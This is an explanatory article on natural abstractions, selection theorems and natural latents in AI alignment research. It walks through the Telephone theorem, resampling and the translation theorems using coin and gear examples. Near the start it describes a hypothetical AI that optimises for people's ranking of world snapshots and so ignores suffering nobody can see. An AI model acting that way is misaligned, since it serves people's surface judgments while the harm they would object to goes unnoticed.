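# Natural abstractions and selection theorems as a route to AI alignment

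## The two claims and the problem they are meant to solve

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Natural abstractions and selection theorems are two linked lines of theoretical work within it, both started by John Wentworth, an independent researcher who publishes mostly on the online forum LessWrong. The work on natural abstractions concerns whether very different minds in the same world end up with roughly the same concepts. The work on selection theorems concerns whether processes such as evolution or machine-learning training favour particular internal structures in agents. Together they are supposed to explain when an AI would share the concepts in which people hold their values.

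### Valuing what another mind may not represent

Suppose a miller wants a gear in her mill to turn at a steady speed. An AI that tracks the metal atom by atom could predict the mill perfectly and still have no single quantity that corresponds to the gear's speed, so it is unclear what it would mean for that AI to keep the speed steady. A physicist can solve this problem for the gear by writing down how its speed depends on the motion of its atoms, but nobody can write such a formula for the things people care about much more, such as a tree, a friend or fairness.

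The miller sees teeth go past and hears the clatter, but she never sees the speed that explains both. A variable that explains what people observe but is not directly observed itself is called a latent variable, or latent. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argued that human values are functions of latents. His opening example is an AI that asks a person to rank snapshots of possible worlds. In one of the worlds, a genocide is quietly under way in an obscure country. Unless the AI already treats that difference as important enough to point out, the person will probably miss it and rank the worlds alike, although she would prefer the one without the genocide. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* describes an AI that optimises for such rankings as optimising for people's estimates of their values. Such an AI would ignore suffering that nobody can see.

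More data does not obviously help. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace the difficulty to an indeterminacy that the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous, in which two models can make exactly the same testable predictions but have radically different internal structures. Two minds can therefore agree about everything they observe and still model the world with different sets of concepts, or ontologies.

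Value learning aims to build an AI that learns what people value and acts on it. De Font-Reaulx writes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that researchers mostly try to infer values from behaviour, but that people care about much more than their actions can show. The AI has to work out the rest from a limited sample, and how well it does so will depend on the concepts it uses to generalise. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a May 2022 interview on the alignment research podcast AXRP, Wentworth argued that a good account of abstraction would shrink this problem enormously. There are far too many ways of assigning value to the states of quantum fields for anyone to search through, but many fewer ways of assigning it to trousers, windows and trees.

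Agent foundations is the more abstract project of defining mathematically what an agent is and what it takes for one to have goals or a model of the world. Wentworth came to it partly through biology. Biologists freely describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information and making decisions as it swims towards sugar, but they model it as a dynamical system with the occasional feedback loop, and nobody knows how to recover its goals from such a model. Neural networks pose the same difficulty. Abstraction is relevant because no physical wall separates an agent from its surroundings, and because goals have to be about something. People, for example, do not have preferences over quantum wavefunctions. It is less clear whether researchers must understand abstraction *first*. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) find the argument plausible, but they point out that one can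 do a lot of useful probability theory without measure theory, its formal groundwork.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis, taken apart

An abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what matters for some predictions. It is natural if a wide range of minds would learn it from the same environment. LessWrong's topic page *Natural Abstraction* gives Wentworth's statement of the hypothesis, which says that for most systems, the information that matters far away can be described with far fewer numbers than the whole system. It also says that these short summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones.

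A gear's speed of rotation can be calculated from any small patch of the gear by averaging the velocities of the atoms there and allowing for the patch's distance from the axis. The exact thermal motion of one atom, by contrast, can't be worked out from a patch on the far side. Information is *redundant* if it can be recovered from many separate parts of a system, as the speed can.

Chan, Lang and Jenner split the natural abstraction hypothesis into two claims that people sometimes treat as one. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information. They also list a background claim, numbered 0, and eight subclaims under these two.

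| | Claim in plain words | The gear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The universe allows good abstractions | A handful of numbers is enough to predict what the gear will do to the mill |
| 1a | Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same, fairly small stock of abstractions | One mind tracks speed, another mass or temperature; none tracks the jitter of a given atom |
| 1b | The stock is roughly discrete | Speed is in it and so is temperature; arbitrary blends of the two are not |
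| 1c | Most general-purpose cognitive systems can learn the whole stock | A mind new to gears will pick up "speed of rotation" once gears matter to it |
| 1d | Humans and machine-learning models both use natural abstractions | The miller and a trained network could both use the speed |
| 2a | Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information | Any patch reveals the speed |
| 2b | Mathematics can define "redundant" precisely | Redraw the atoms of one patch at random, given all the others, and the speed survives |
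| 2c | Most information in our universe is not redundant | Almost every fact about the atoms stays where it is |
| 2d | Locality, noise and chaos are the main reasons | Collisions scramble an atom's motion long before any trace of it crosses the gear |

The informal argument for universality starts from the observation that most ways of discarding information are useless. A summary that keeps only the jitter of a single atom, for example, would be no use to a miller. Minds also tend to need predictions about similar things, because noise wipes out most influences before they travel far. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The cat's position and direction will affect the mouse in ways it could predict, but the movement of each of the cat's hairs never will. Different minds therefore have reason to settle on similar summaries. The argument makes *some* convergence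 very likely but doesn't establish how much.

Some of the nine claims are much bolder than others. Some version of claim 0 is uncontentious, and 2c is a more formal version of it, though nobody has proved that the redundant part of the world is small. Claim 2d is fairly ordinary physical reasoning. Interactions are local, so information must pass through many layers to reach many places, and most of it is lost on the way. Even 1a is hard to deny in a weak form, but its strong form is bold, and also vague because it depends on which cognitive systems count. Wentworth's working answer in 2023 was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures".

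Subclaim 1b is probably the boldest. A system could track the gear's speed and temperature separately, or it could track only a weighted sum of the two. Varying the weights gives a continuous family of abstractions, each of which keeps slightly different information. If minds vary along that continuum, someone who uses examples to point an AI at a human concept might get a slightly different concept instead. Claim 2a does not rule this out. Speed and temperature can each be read from any patch, so any weighted sum of them can be too. Under the hypothesis, all natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, but many such functions are not natural abstractions. Chan, Lang and Jenner found no theorem showing that abstractions are discrete, and the mathematics they reviewed defines all the redundant information as a single whole.

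Claim 1c is also bold because it rules out an advanced AI whose concepts people could never learn, except that a larger system may track things in more detail than a human brain can hold. Charlie Steiner, another writer on alignment, has in effect questioned both 1b and 1c. He suggests that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for the idea to be useful, or that AI systems may not learn enough of them. Claim 2b is more about whether somebody has found the right definition than about the world, and Wentworth told the three reviewers that he was less confident in it than in most of the other claims. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) openly opposes the hypothesis as a whole.

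Philosophers have long asked whether some categories, called natural kinds, follow real divisions in the world or whether all categories are human conventions. The universality claim implies that some do follow real divisions, and it allows for more of them than many philosophers would. Many philosophers doubt that artefacts can be natural kinds, but on Wentworth's view a car or a gear can be as natural an abstraction as a tree.

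### Selection theorems

Even a complete theory of the abstractions available in the world would leave open what goes on inside an AI. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, September 2021) proposed a second programme to address that question. Wentworth defines a selection theorem as a result about which *type signatures* of agents a selection process will favour in some broad class of environments. He names natural selection, machine-learning training and economic profitability as selection processes. Evolution keeps the organisms that reproduce, training adjusts a network towards a better score, and a market removes firms that keep losing money.

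The term "type signature" comes from programming, where it states what kind of thing a function takes in and gives back. For an agent, Wentworth breaks it into three questions. What are the agent's components, and what kind of data structure could represent each one? What passes between the components, and between them and the environment? And how does this abstract description relate to the physical system that makes up the agent? Take a governor, a device that holds the miller's gear at a set speed. One description of it has two components, a target speed and an estimate of the current speed. Its input is a reading from the shaft, and its output is a change in the flow of water. The third question is then which weights, springs or transistors, if any, correspond to the target and the estimate.

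A selection theorem can be quite modest by this definition. It need not answer all three questions, and it need not mention selection. A proof that every best-performing strategy has some feature will qualify, on the understanding that selection tends, other things equal, to find strategies that perform well. That understanding carries a lot of weight, because real evolution and real training stop well short of the optimum. The best-known examples, the coherence theorems, show that any strategy which no other strategy beats outright is equivalent to maximising expected utility. They yield a utility function and a probability distribution. They also assume a fixed menu of bets, and "equivalent" refers to behaviour, so the agent's internals could be almost anything. Other candidates are still only patterns in search of a theorem. Organisms that stay in one place do not usually develop brains,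 for instance, and Wentworth wonders whether that could become a general result about agents. (He had gone off the name by 2022, and told AXRP that he needed better marketing.)

A theorem that systems under selection come to use natural abstractions would join the two programmes. In the same interview, Wentworth explained why he keeps the two ideas apart. Abstraction mostly concerns the structure of the world, while selection theorems concern the internal structure of the selected system. The claim that the system's structure comes to mirror the world's is informative only because the two are different things.

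Good performance alone is not enough to prove the theorem, and Wentworth gave a counterexample. An agent could encrypt its inputs, compute on the encrypted data, and decrypt its outputs. Its behaviour could be optimal even if nobody could recognise the gear's speed in anything inside it. Wentworth conjectures that the theorem also needs robustness, because selection favours solutions that keep working when the parameters or the data change a little, and he thinks those solutions rely heavily on natural abstractions. Chan, Lang and Jenner reported in 2023 that no selection theorem yet implied any form of universality. More recent theorems by Wentworth and Lorell concern natural latents, a class of latents that one agent can be sure of translating from another's model. These theorems assume that the two agents' predictions already agree, and they do not show that training would produce such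 latents.

### Measuring information with a coin

Most of the theorems about abstraction use a few quantities from information theory, and tossing coins is enough to define them.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because it is easier to predict, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. It is zero exactly when X determines Y.

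*Mutual information* is the number of bits that one variable carries about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). If a friend watches a fair coin toss and always reports the result correctly, her report carries 1 bit about the toss. If she gets it wrong one time in ten, whichever way the coin landed, H(X|Y) is about 0.47 bits, so her report carries about 0.53 bits.

Suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. An observer draws one without looking and tosses it twice. The tosses agree 82% of the time, and the mutual information between them is about 0.32 bits. Once the observer learns which coin it is, the first toss gives no further information about the second, which means the tosses are *conditionally independent* given the coin.

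*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far a simplified model Q is from the true distribution P: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero only when the two are the same. A model that treats the two tosses as tosses of separate fair coins gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 25%. The true probabilities are 41% each for two heads and two tails, and 9% for each mixed outcome. The divergence is 0.32 bits, the same as the tosses' mutual information, because mutual information is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the one that would hold if the variables were independent. Wentworth and Lorell measure approximation error by KL divergence. A condition such as "these variables are independent given the latent" holds to within ε if the true distribution diverges by at most ε from the one that the condition describes. For the condition "Y is a function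 of X", the error is H(Y|X). They need this tolerance because exact conditions seldom hold in the cases they study.

The coin in the bag is a reasonable analogy for the gear's speed. After one toss, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain about which coin it is. After a thousand tosses, almost none remains, and any other thousand tosses would identify the coin equally well, just as any large enough patch of atoms reveals the gear's speed. The exact order of heads and tails in one run is like the jitter of a single atom, because someone who already knows the coin can't learn anything more about that order from other runs.

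These measures count everything an observer with unlimited computing power could work out, which limits anything built on them. A scrambled copy of a message may share all its information with the original and still be useless to anyone who cannot unscramble it. For this reason, Chan, Lang and Jenner doubt that information theory alone can express what people mean by "the same concept".

### What could count as evidence

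Proof can settle if-then claims. It could show whether rival definitions of redundant information are equivalent (2b), or whether a given selection pressure forces a given structure. It cannot establish that most information in our universe is local (2c), because mathematical worlds where this is false are easy to construct.

Testing 2c, and the explanation of it in 2d, requires measurement or simulation. Researchers can model a gear or a gas in detail, compute what a distant patch reveals, and count how many numbers are needed to express it. Experiments with trained networks can provide evidence on 2a and 1b by checking whether many networks in the same environment represent speed and temperature separately or store some blend of the two. Such experiments can also test a selection theorem by training agents under its assumptions and inspecting the result. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth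 says he thinks these tests are most useful when they fail.

Comparing existing minds gives the most direct evidence on 1a, 1c and 1d, but it is also the easiest evidence to read too much into. People have similar brains, so agreement among them is weak evidence about minds in general. Many neural networks learn from text and pictures that people made, so they may simply inherit human concepts. A missing concept also shows little, because 1a allows each mind its own subset of the shared abstractions. Someone who has never seen snow, for example, will have no concept of it. A mind that worked with gears every day and consistently divided them up differently from the way we do would be much stronger evidence against universality.

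## Early theorems: which information survives at a distance

Wentworth's first definition of abstraction, from around 2020, was based on distance rather than redundancy. It defined an abstraction of an object as any information about it that helps predict things far away. His slides *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* include the gas law PV = nRT, which relates a handful of numbers, whereas a complete description of the gas would list every molecule's position and velocity.

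Wentworth wanted to turn this definition into a tool for finding the abstractions in a given system, so that experimenters could check whether trained networks use them. Calculating them directly is infeasible, because a hundred patches of a wooden chair with ten possible states each have 10¹⁰⁰ joint states, and the calculation needs a probability for every one. He first tried linear approximations, which only need to track how strongly quantities vary together. In one case on the slides, the strongest shared pattern outweighs the next by a factor of about 5,000, as one would hope if a single number captured most of what the parts share. But the linear approach did not work out, as Chan, Lang and Jenner report in *Natural Abstractions*, and he turned to theorems that would narrow down what an abstraction could look like.

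### The Telephone theorem

Wentworth's post *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) models the physical world as a game of Telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next. For example, a toaster warms a distant thermometer through many layers of air, and it affects each layer only through the one before. A sequence with this property, M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, is a Markov chain. The theorem describes what information about M₀ remains in Mₙ when n is large.

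Suppose the message is two independent fair bits. Each player copies the first bit exactly but flips the second with probability 0.1. After n steps, the second bit differs from the original with probability (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2.

| Steps | Chance that the noisy bit is now wrong | Bits it carries about its origin | Bits the copied bit carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 | 1 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.32 | 1 |
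| 5 | 34% | 0.08 | 1 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.008 | 1 |
| 20 | 49% | 0.0001 | 1 |

The noisy bit is partly informative for a few steps but becomes useless in the long run, while the other bit stays intact. Wentworth argues that in any long chain, information disappears unless the late steps pass it on almost perfectly.

More precisely, the theorem is that every message Mₙ has a summary fₙ(Mₙ) that is a *sufficient statistic* for M₀, meaning it predicts M₀ as well as the whole of Mₙ does, and that these summaries converge to a limit as n grows. The summary is the set of probabilities that Mₙ gives for the original message, P(M₀ | Mₙ).

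The proof starts from the fact that information about M₀ can only fall along the chain, since no player knows more about the original than the previous message revealed. It cannot fall below zero, so if it was finite to begin with, it must level off. Far enough along, Mₙ and some later message Mₙ₊ₖ therefore carry almost the same amount of information about M₀. In a Markov chain the difference between those amounts is I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊ₖ), which is how much the earlier message would still tell someone who already had the later one. So the earlier message adds almost nothing to the later one. The later message adds exactly nothing to the earlier one, because everything it carries about M₀ came through there. The two must then support nearly the same beliefs about the original:

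P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ, Mₙ₊ₖ) ≈ P(M₀ | Mₙ₊ₖ)

Wentworth gave a fairly detailed sketch of this argument, and Chan, Lang and Jenner turned it into a full proof.

In the two-bit game, a player who receives "1, 1" after one step is certain that the first bit began as 1 and 90% confident that the second did too. After ten steps, confidence about the second bit falls to 55%. In the limit it is 50% whichever value arrives, so the limiting summary depends only on the copied bit.

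### Why constraints carry what survives

Suppose Mₙ₊₁ carries exactly the information about M₀ that Mₙ does. Then P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) for every pair of messages that can occur together. The left side depends only on Mₙ and the right side only on Mₙ₊₁, so some quantity can be computed exactly from either message. Wentworth calls an equality of this kind a *deterministic constraint*. The shared quantity contains all the conserved information. In Telephone it might be the length of the message, if every player gets the length right. For a sealed box of gas observed at successive moments, the shared quantities are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. These are equivalent to the variables physicists already use for a gas, which is a large part of the theorem's appeal.

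However, the constraints don't have to be exact. In the two-bit game, the probabilities for the noisy bit never stop changing, but they get closer together at each step. *The Telephone Theorem* gives a more interesting example using string. Someone cuts two pieces to match the length of an original, throws the original away, then cuts two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. Suppose each cut is off by about 1 mm. No string exactly matches its parent, but information about the original length survives forever. As the number of strings doubles, each generation adds less new error to the average length, and the total error in that average never exceeds about 1 mm. (With only one copy per generation, the error would be about 10 mm after a hundred cuts and would keep growing.) The constraint is that the average length in one generation nearly equals the average in the next. Wentworth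 suspected that all constraints that hold only in the limit come from this sort of averaging, but he had no proof.

To apply the theorem to a physical object, one draws nested boundaries around part of it. Each boundary is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that screens off the inside from the outside, so that all influence between them passes through it. The blankets serve as the messages. Finding abstractions then means solving equations for quantities on which neighbouring blankets agree, which is hard but far more feasible than summing over 10¹⁰⁰ states. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), Wentworth wrote that the Telephone theorem had been his main foundation for about a year and a half.

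In a comment under the original post, Lang gave what he called an uncharitable summary of the theorem: remembering P(M₀ | Mₙ) is enough to predict M₀, which is a tautology, and we can't keep losing information forever. He thought Wentworth wanted a stronger result, in which familiar quantities such as pressure or an average length could replace those probabilities, and he saw no general way to find such quantities. This seems right as a reading of the mathematics. The theorem establishes that a stable summary exists, but we need physics to identify that summary as the energy of the gas.

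### Redundancy by resampling

The Telephone theorem has another awkward feature, which is that somebody has to choose the blankets. Different sequences of blankets amount to different notions of "far away", and each can produce its own summary. *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, which Wentworth posted in February 2022, replaces them with a procedure that needs only a list of variables and their joint probability distribution:

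1. Draw a starting value for every variable.
2. Pick one variable at random and throw its value away.
3. Draw a new value for it, using its probabilities given the current values of all the others.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times, then ask what the final values reveal about the starting ones.

Redundant information is the information about the starting values that remains after a very long run of redrawing each value to fit the others. Its quantity is the mutual information I(X⁰; X^∞), where X⁰ is the starting set of values and X^∞ is the set after the run. Wentworth's example is a collection of human genomes. If you discard one and draw a new one to fit the rest, the new genome will match the old one wherever everybody has the same sequence. At a site where 10% of people carry a mutation, the new genome will carry it about 10% of the time, whether or not the old one did.

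Statisticians know this procedure as Gibbs sampling, except that the standard version goes through the variables in a fixed order. They use it to draw samples from complicated distributions, and they want the influence of the starting values to vanish quickly. In large models that influence often lasts for an impractically long time, and Wentworth was looking for this persistence.

Redrawing variables can lose information much as passing it along the chain in the Telephone theorem does. Suppose a coin toss has a written record. If the record is always right, either can be recovered from the other, so the result survives any number of redraws. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw adds another noisy step, and the tenth new value carries only 0.008 bits about the original record. To survive repeated redraws, information must therefore be readable *exactly* from two places, or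 from so many places that the errors average out.

In any finite system where every combination of values is possible, resampling eventually destroys all the information. Suppose 10,000 people measure a stick, each with an error of about 1 mm, and we alternately redraw the length and the measurements. Each round moves the length roughly 0.01 mm in a random direction, so it drifts about 0.1 mm after a hundred rounds and about 10 mm after a million. The length counts as redundant if the number of measurements goes to infinity much faster than the number of rounds, but not if the number of rounds grows much faster. Wentworth noted this problem and left it open.

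Resampling does not need a notion of distance, because any information that travels through many layers must be computable from each of them. When resampling redraws part of one layer, the other layers still determine that information. So resampling should preserve every summary that the Telephone theorem could produce, for every choice of blankets, and a single set of redundant information should contain them all. Chan, Lang and Jenner find this argument plausible but did not manage to prove it formally.

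Wentworth also argued that once the redundant information is known, far-apart parts of the system are independent of each other. For a gear, this would mean that once we know how fast it is turning, we can learn nothing about the rattling of atoms on one side from the rattling on the other. His derivation relied on an earlier theorem in the same post, that variables which interact only with their neighbours still do so after conditioning on the redundant information. He later told the three reviewers that his proof of this theorem was incorrect and that the theorem might be false.

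It is also unclear whose probabilities the redraws should use. A commenter on the post pointed out that if they belong to some observer, the resulting abstractions may depend on that observer, which the programme was meant to avoid. Wentworth told another commenter that he was working from a "God's eye" model of the world and meant to come back to the agents inside it later.

Whether information is redundant also depends on the choice of variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine two particles on a line that are always on the same side of some point. Each position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the side is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physics is local and so gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, since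 no sensible description mixes patches of space that are far apart. One of the reviewers was not convinced, because the centre of mass of many particles does mix distant patches and is a reasonable variable to use.

### Minimal latents

By the end of 2022 Wentworth had a third definition, the *minimal* latent, which requires neither blankets nor a process that runs forever. It starts from latents Λ that make variables X₁, …, Xₙ all independent of one another once Λ is known. Many latents meet this condition. For a thousand tosses of a coin drawn from the bag of two bent coins, "which coin it is" works, and so does "which coin it is, plus the exact result of the first toss". The minimal latent contains only the information about the variables that every other such latent also contains.

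The minimal latent contains only redundant information, meaning information that is still available after any one variable is discarded. If all of the variables except one, say X₇, are held fixed, only X₇ is uncertain and it has nothing left to depend on. The other variables together therefore count as a latent that makes everything independent. By definition, the minimal latent carries no information about the system that this latent lacks, so its information is still available without X₇. The same argument applies to every other variable, so resampling one variable at a time would preserve this information.

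Distance and minimal latents are two independently plausible ideas of what a good abstraction is, and both lead back to redundancy. Chan, Lang and Jenner count this in favour of the redundant information hypothesis, but they stress that the argument is informal. Requiring information to survive the loss of only one variable is also a weak condition. If a system contained two copies of every variable, all of its information would meet it, so a useful definition would probably have to require information to survive the loss of several variables at once.

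A minimal latent also need not exist. With only two tosses of the bent coin, knowing the coin makes the tosses independent, but one toss does not settle which coin it is. No other latent does better, and the exact conditions contradict one another. With a thousand tosses they very nearly hold. A definition that is exact therefore excludes cases in which the intended answer is obvious, and this is one reason why the later work on natural latents allows for error. (Resampling returned in that work as well, in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024).)

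### The generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

Even with the right abstraction, describing how the remaining details behave might require an enormous table. Wentworth hoped to show that the details always follow a convenient kind of formula, so he extended the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, a classical result in statistics.

The number of heads is all that a thousand tosses can tell us about a coin's bias. The order adds nothing. In the classical theorem, data points are independent draws from one distribution, and if a summary of fixed length is enough however many draws there are, then under some technical conditions the distribution belongs to the *exponential family*. Its members have the form

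P(X | θ) = h(X) · exp(U(θ) · G(X)) / Z(θ)

Here θ stands for the unknown parameters, G(X) is the summary, U(θ) sets how much weight each part of the summary gets, h(X) does not depend on θ, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a coin lands heads with probability θ, a particular sequence of n tosses with k heads has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which fits the form with G = k and U = ln(θ/(1 − θ)). Normal distributions also fit this form.

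Wentworth's generalisation allows the variables to interact instead of requiring independent draws, as long as each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system contains all the information in the data about θ, the distribution has the exponential form, apart from extra factors involving a relatively small set of exceptional variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner proved this, though some technical conditions still need to be clarified.

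The theorem is about learning parameters, though, not abstraction. To connect the two, Wentworth wanted to replace θ with the information that resampling conserves. This requires that the conserved information be low-dimensional and that, once it is known, the details interact only with their neighbours. The second requirement is the theorem about local interactions whose proof had failed. Wentworth announced a proof of the connection in 2022, but by the time of the 2023 review he had decided that the proof was wrong, and he put the chance that the statement itself is false at 80%. This does not affect the generalised theorem, but the theorem's relevance to natural abstractions is now unclear.

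### What the theorems leave open

In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth called it "basically proven", assuming his proofs held up, that the information which matters far away is *much smaller* than the system. That claim depends on the dimension of the summary, which he noted he had not yet dealt with. If the players in Telephone copied a million bits perfectly, the theorem would hold and the summary would be a million bits long. He later agreed that he had been overexcited. His experience with physics had led him to assume that deterministic constraints would be few, which he now thought was arguably untrue in general.

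The theorems also do not divide the surviving information into separate concepts, which subclaim 1b requires. If the players copied both bits exactly, the two bits would satisfy the theorem, but so would the first bit paired with a bit that records whether the two match.

The theorems are even further from showing that minds converge, because they describe only a probability distribution. *The Telephone Theorem* does suggest that all the natural abstractions in an environment fit into one global ontology, and that each agent's ontology estimates part of it. But Wentworth added that this holds to the extent that the agents rely on natural abstractions, which is what a convergence result would need to show.

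Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that the theorems describe an infinite limit, while nearly everything people care about happens at a finite distance. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away. In another galaxy, or at the end of the universe, noise has wiped it out, so a strict reading of the limit would not count it as an abstraction. The theorem also does not specify how far away is far enough. A chain that preserved a bit for a million steps and then scrambled it would still satisfy the theorem. The reviewers ask whether there are distinct scales at which certain information stays stable, or whether one level of description shades gradually into the next.

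Wentworth fully agreed with this objection. He said that finite approximations were clearly the right approach and had been a major focus of his for the previous couple of months. He also used them to defend his loose proofs. He had not wanted to polish a formal version that he expected to replace, and had kept his sketches at a level of detail that he thought would carry over. One reviewer replied that most of the work would be turning the ideas into substantial statements about finite systems. Wentworth conceded that the reviewers' instincts might be better than his, because the finite case had already proved harder than he expected.

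He did have one result to show them that held for a finite number of variables, though it was unpublished at the time. Take n variables that together carry some information about a target Y, and repeatedly remove the variable whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss cannot exceed the entropy of Y, so at some stage the largest possible loss from removing one variable must be at most H(Y)/n. With a thousand variables and a one-bit target, that is a thousandth of a bit. Any one of the remaining variables can then be dropped with almost no loss, so what they reveal about Y is redundant to within a known error. They may reveal very little about Y, or nothing, and it was only a hypothesis that interesting abstractions would be found at such stages. Wentworth and Lorell later said that a major piece, the handling of approximation, had been missing until they worked out the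 conditions for natural latents.

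## When one mind's concept can be translated into another's

The theory of natural latents needs no infinite limit. It works with as few as two variables, and its conditions may hold only approximately, with the error measured in bits. Unlike the earlier theorems, it also includes a second mind. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be certain that another agent's concepts contain the information in its own, without knowing what the other's concepts are. Their first version of the theory, from 2023, used looser conditions, and *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* introduced the stricter ones in July 2024.

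### Two agents and two observables

Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents, who hold beliefs as probabilities and update them on evidence. Each has learned a model of the same world. Both make predictions about at least two variables, called observables, X₁ and X₂, and they give the same probability to every combination of the observables' values. They may explain those probabilities with completely different latents, Λᴬ and Λᴮ, as long as each agent's latents account for the whole connection between the observables.

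That last requirement is *mediation*. Given the latent, the observables are independent of each other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

It holds to within ε if I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε, so that at most ε bits of shared information bypass the latent. *Redundancy* is the condition that each observable reveals the latent on its own. In the exact case there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

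In the approximate case, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both at most ε. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

Suppose a machine stamps the day's date on two tickets and gives each a random serial number. For someone who doesn't know the date, the date is a natural latent between the tickets. It is redundant because either ticket reveals it, and it mediates because, once the date is known, one serial number gives no information about the other. The month alone is redundant but does not mediate, because the day on one ticket would still predict the day on the other. The date together with the first serial number mediates but is not redundant, because the second ticket doesn't show the first one's number.

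### A mediator determines anything redundant

Most of the theory follows from one theorem. If Λ mediates between the observables, and another latent Λ′ can be recovered from each observable alone, then Λ determines Λ′.

This is because X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is fixed, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ′, so they always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies. (If two people roll dice in separate rooms and always get the same number, the dice must have that number on every face.) So once Λ is fixed, Λ′ is fixed too. With more than two observables, the same argument works for any two of them.

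The approximate version adds up the leaks:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

Someone who knows Λ may still be unsure about Λ′. Looking at X₁ would remove some of that uncertainty and leave at most H(Λ′ | X₁). The amount removed is at most the dependence between X₁ and X₂ that remains given Λ, plus H(Λ′ | X₂), which is small because X₂ nearly determines Λ′. If the mediation error is ε_med and both redundancy errors are at most ε_red, the total uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most ε_med + 2ε_red, which is the bound in the paper.

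Three corollaries follow. A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it, which makes it the *smallest* mediator. For example, any latent that makes the two tickets independent must determine the date, whatever else it contains. A natural latent is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant latent, which makes it the *largest* redundant latent. The date, for instance, determines the month, the weekday and whether it is a leap year. Finally, any two natural latents determine each other, so they are *isomorphic*, like a calendar date and a count of days since 1900. If the conditions hold only approximately, each latent leaves a little uncertainty about the other.

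Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the first two corollaries give minds a reason to converge. A system that must pass its information through a narrow channel before making predictions has a use for the smallest mediator, and one that must cope with the loss of any single input has a use for the largest redundant latent. They offer this as intuition, and the paper proves no theorem about what a mind will learn.

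Isomorphism does not settle subclaim 1b, that the shared abstractions are discrete. An agent that stored two different blends of a gear's speed and temperature could have a latent isomorphic to the speed-temperature pair, even though neither blend would be the speed itself.

### When translation is guaranteed

Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses. The paper's second theorem is that she can guarantee this if and only if her latent is natural.

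The "if" half is the first corollary. Bob's latent is a mediator, and every mediator determines a natural latent.

For the "only if" half, suppose Bob takes the first observable as his latent, so Λᴮ = X₁. This is allowed because, once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's guarantee covers every allowed choice, so her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Her latent is therefore redundant, and since it mediates by assumption, it is natural.

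In the ticket example, this Bob has no concept of a date and has only memorised one ticket. Alice can still recover the date from what he remembers, but she couldn't recover her concept if it were "the date and the second serial number".

The "only if" half therefore depends on allowing a Bob whose concept is a raw copy of one observation. Few minds would use such a concept, and a weaker condition might be enough for Alice if Bob were limited to more sensible ones. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that their condition is the most general one when nothing further restricts Bob.

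The guarantee also runs in only one direction, since Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice's lacks. It doesn't ensure that Bob could work out the value of Alice's concept from a single concept of his own. Λᴮ stands for everything he uses to explain the observables, so the date might be spread across several of his concepts.

Bob could also be a future scientist. If an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and its successor explains all the interactions between them, a natural latent of the old theory will be a function of the new theory's latents. In principle, a physicist could use this to check whether a concept will carry over into a theory that hasn't been developed yet, much as Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity.

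### Two batches of coin tosses

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example of the first theorem. Carol has a coin and considers every bias Λ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times and records the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two batches are the observables X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

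Given the bias, the batches are independent, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch reveals its own median exactly. The second batch nearly always reveals it too, because both batches usually have the same majority. Averaging the uncertainty about the first median over all 1,001² possible pairs of head counts gives a remaining error of about 0.058 bits.

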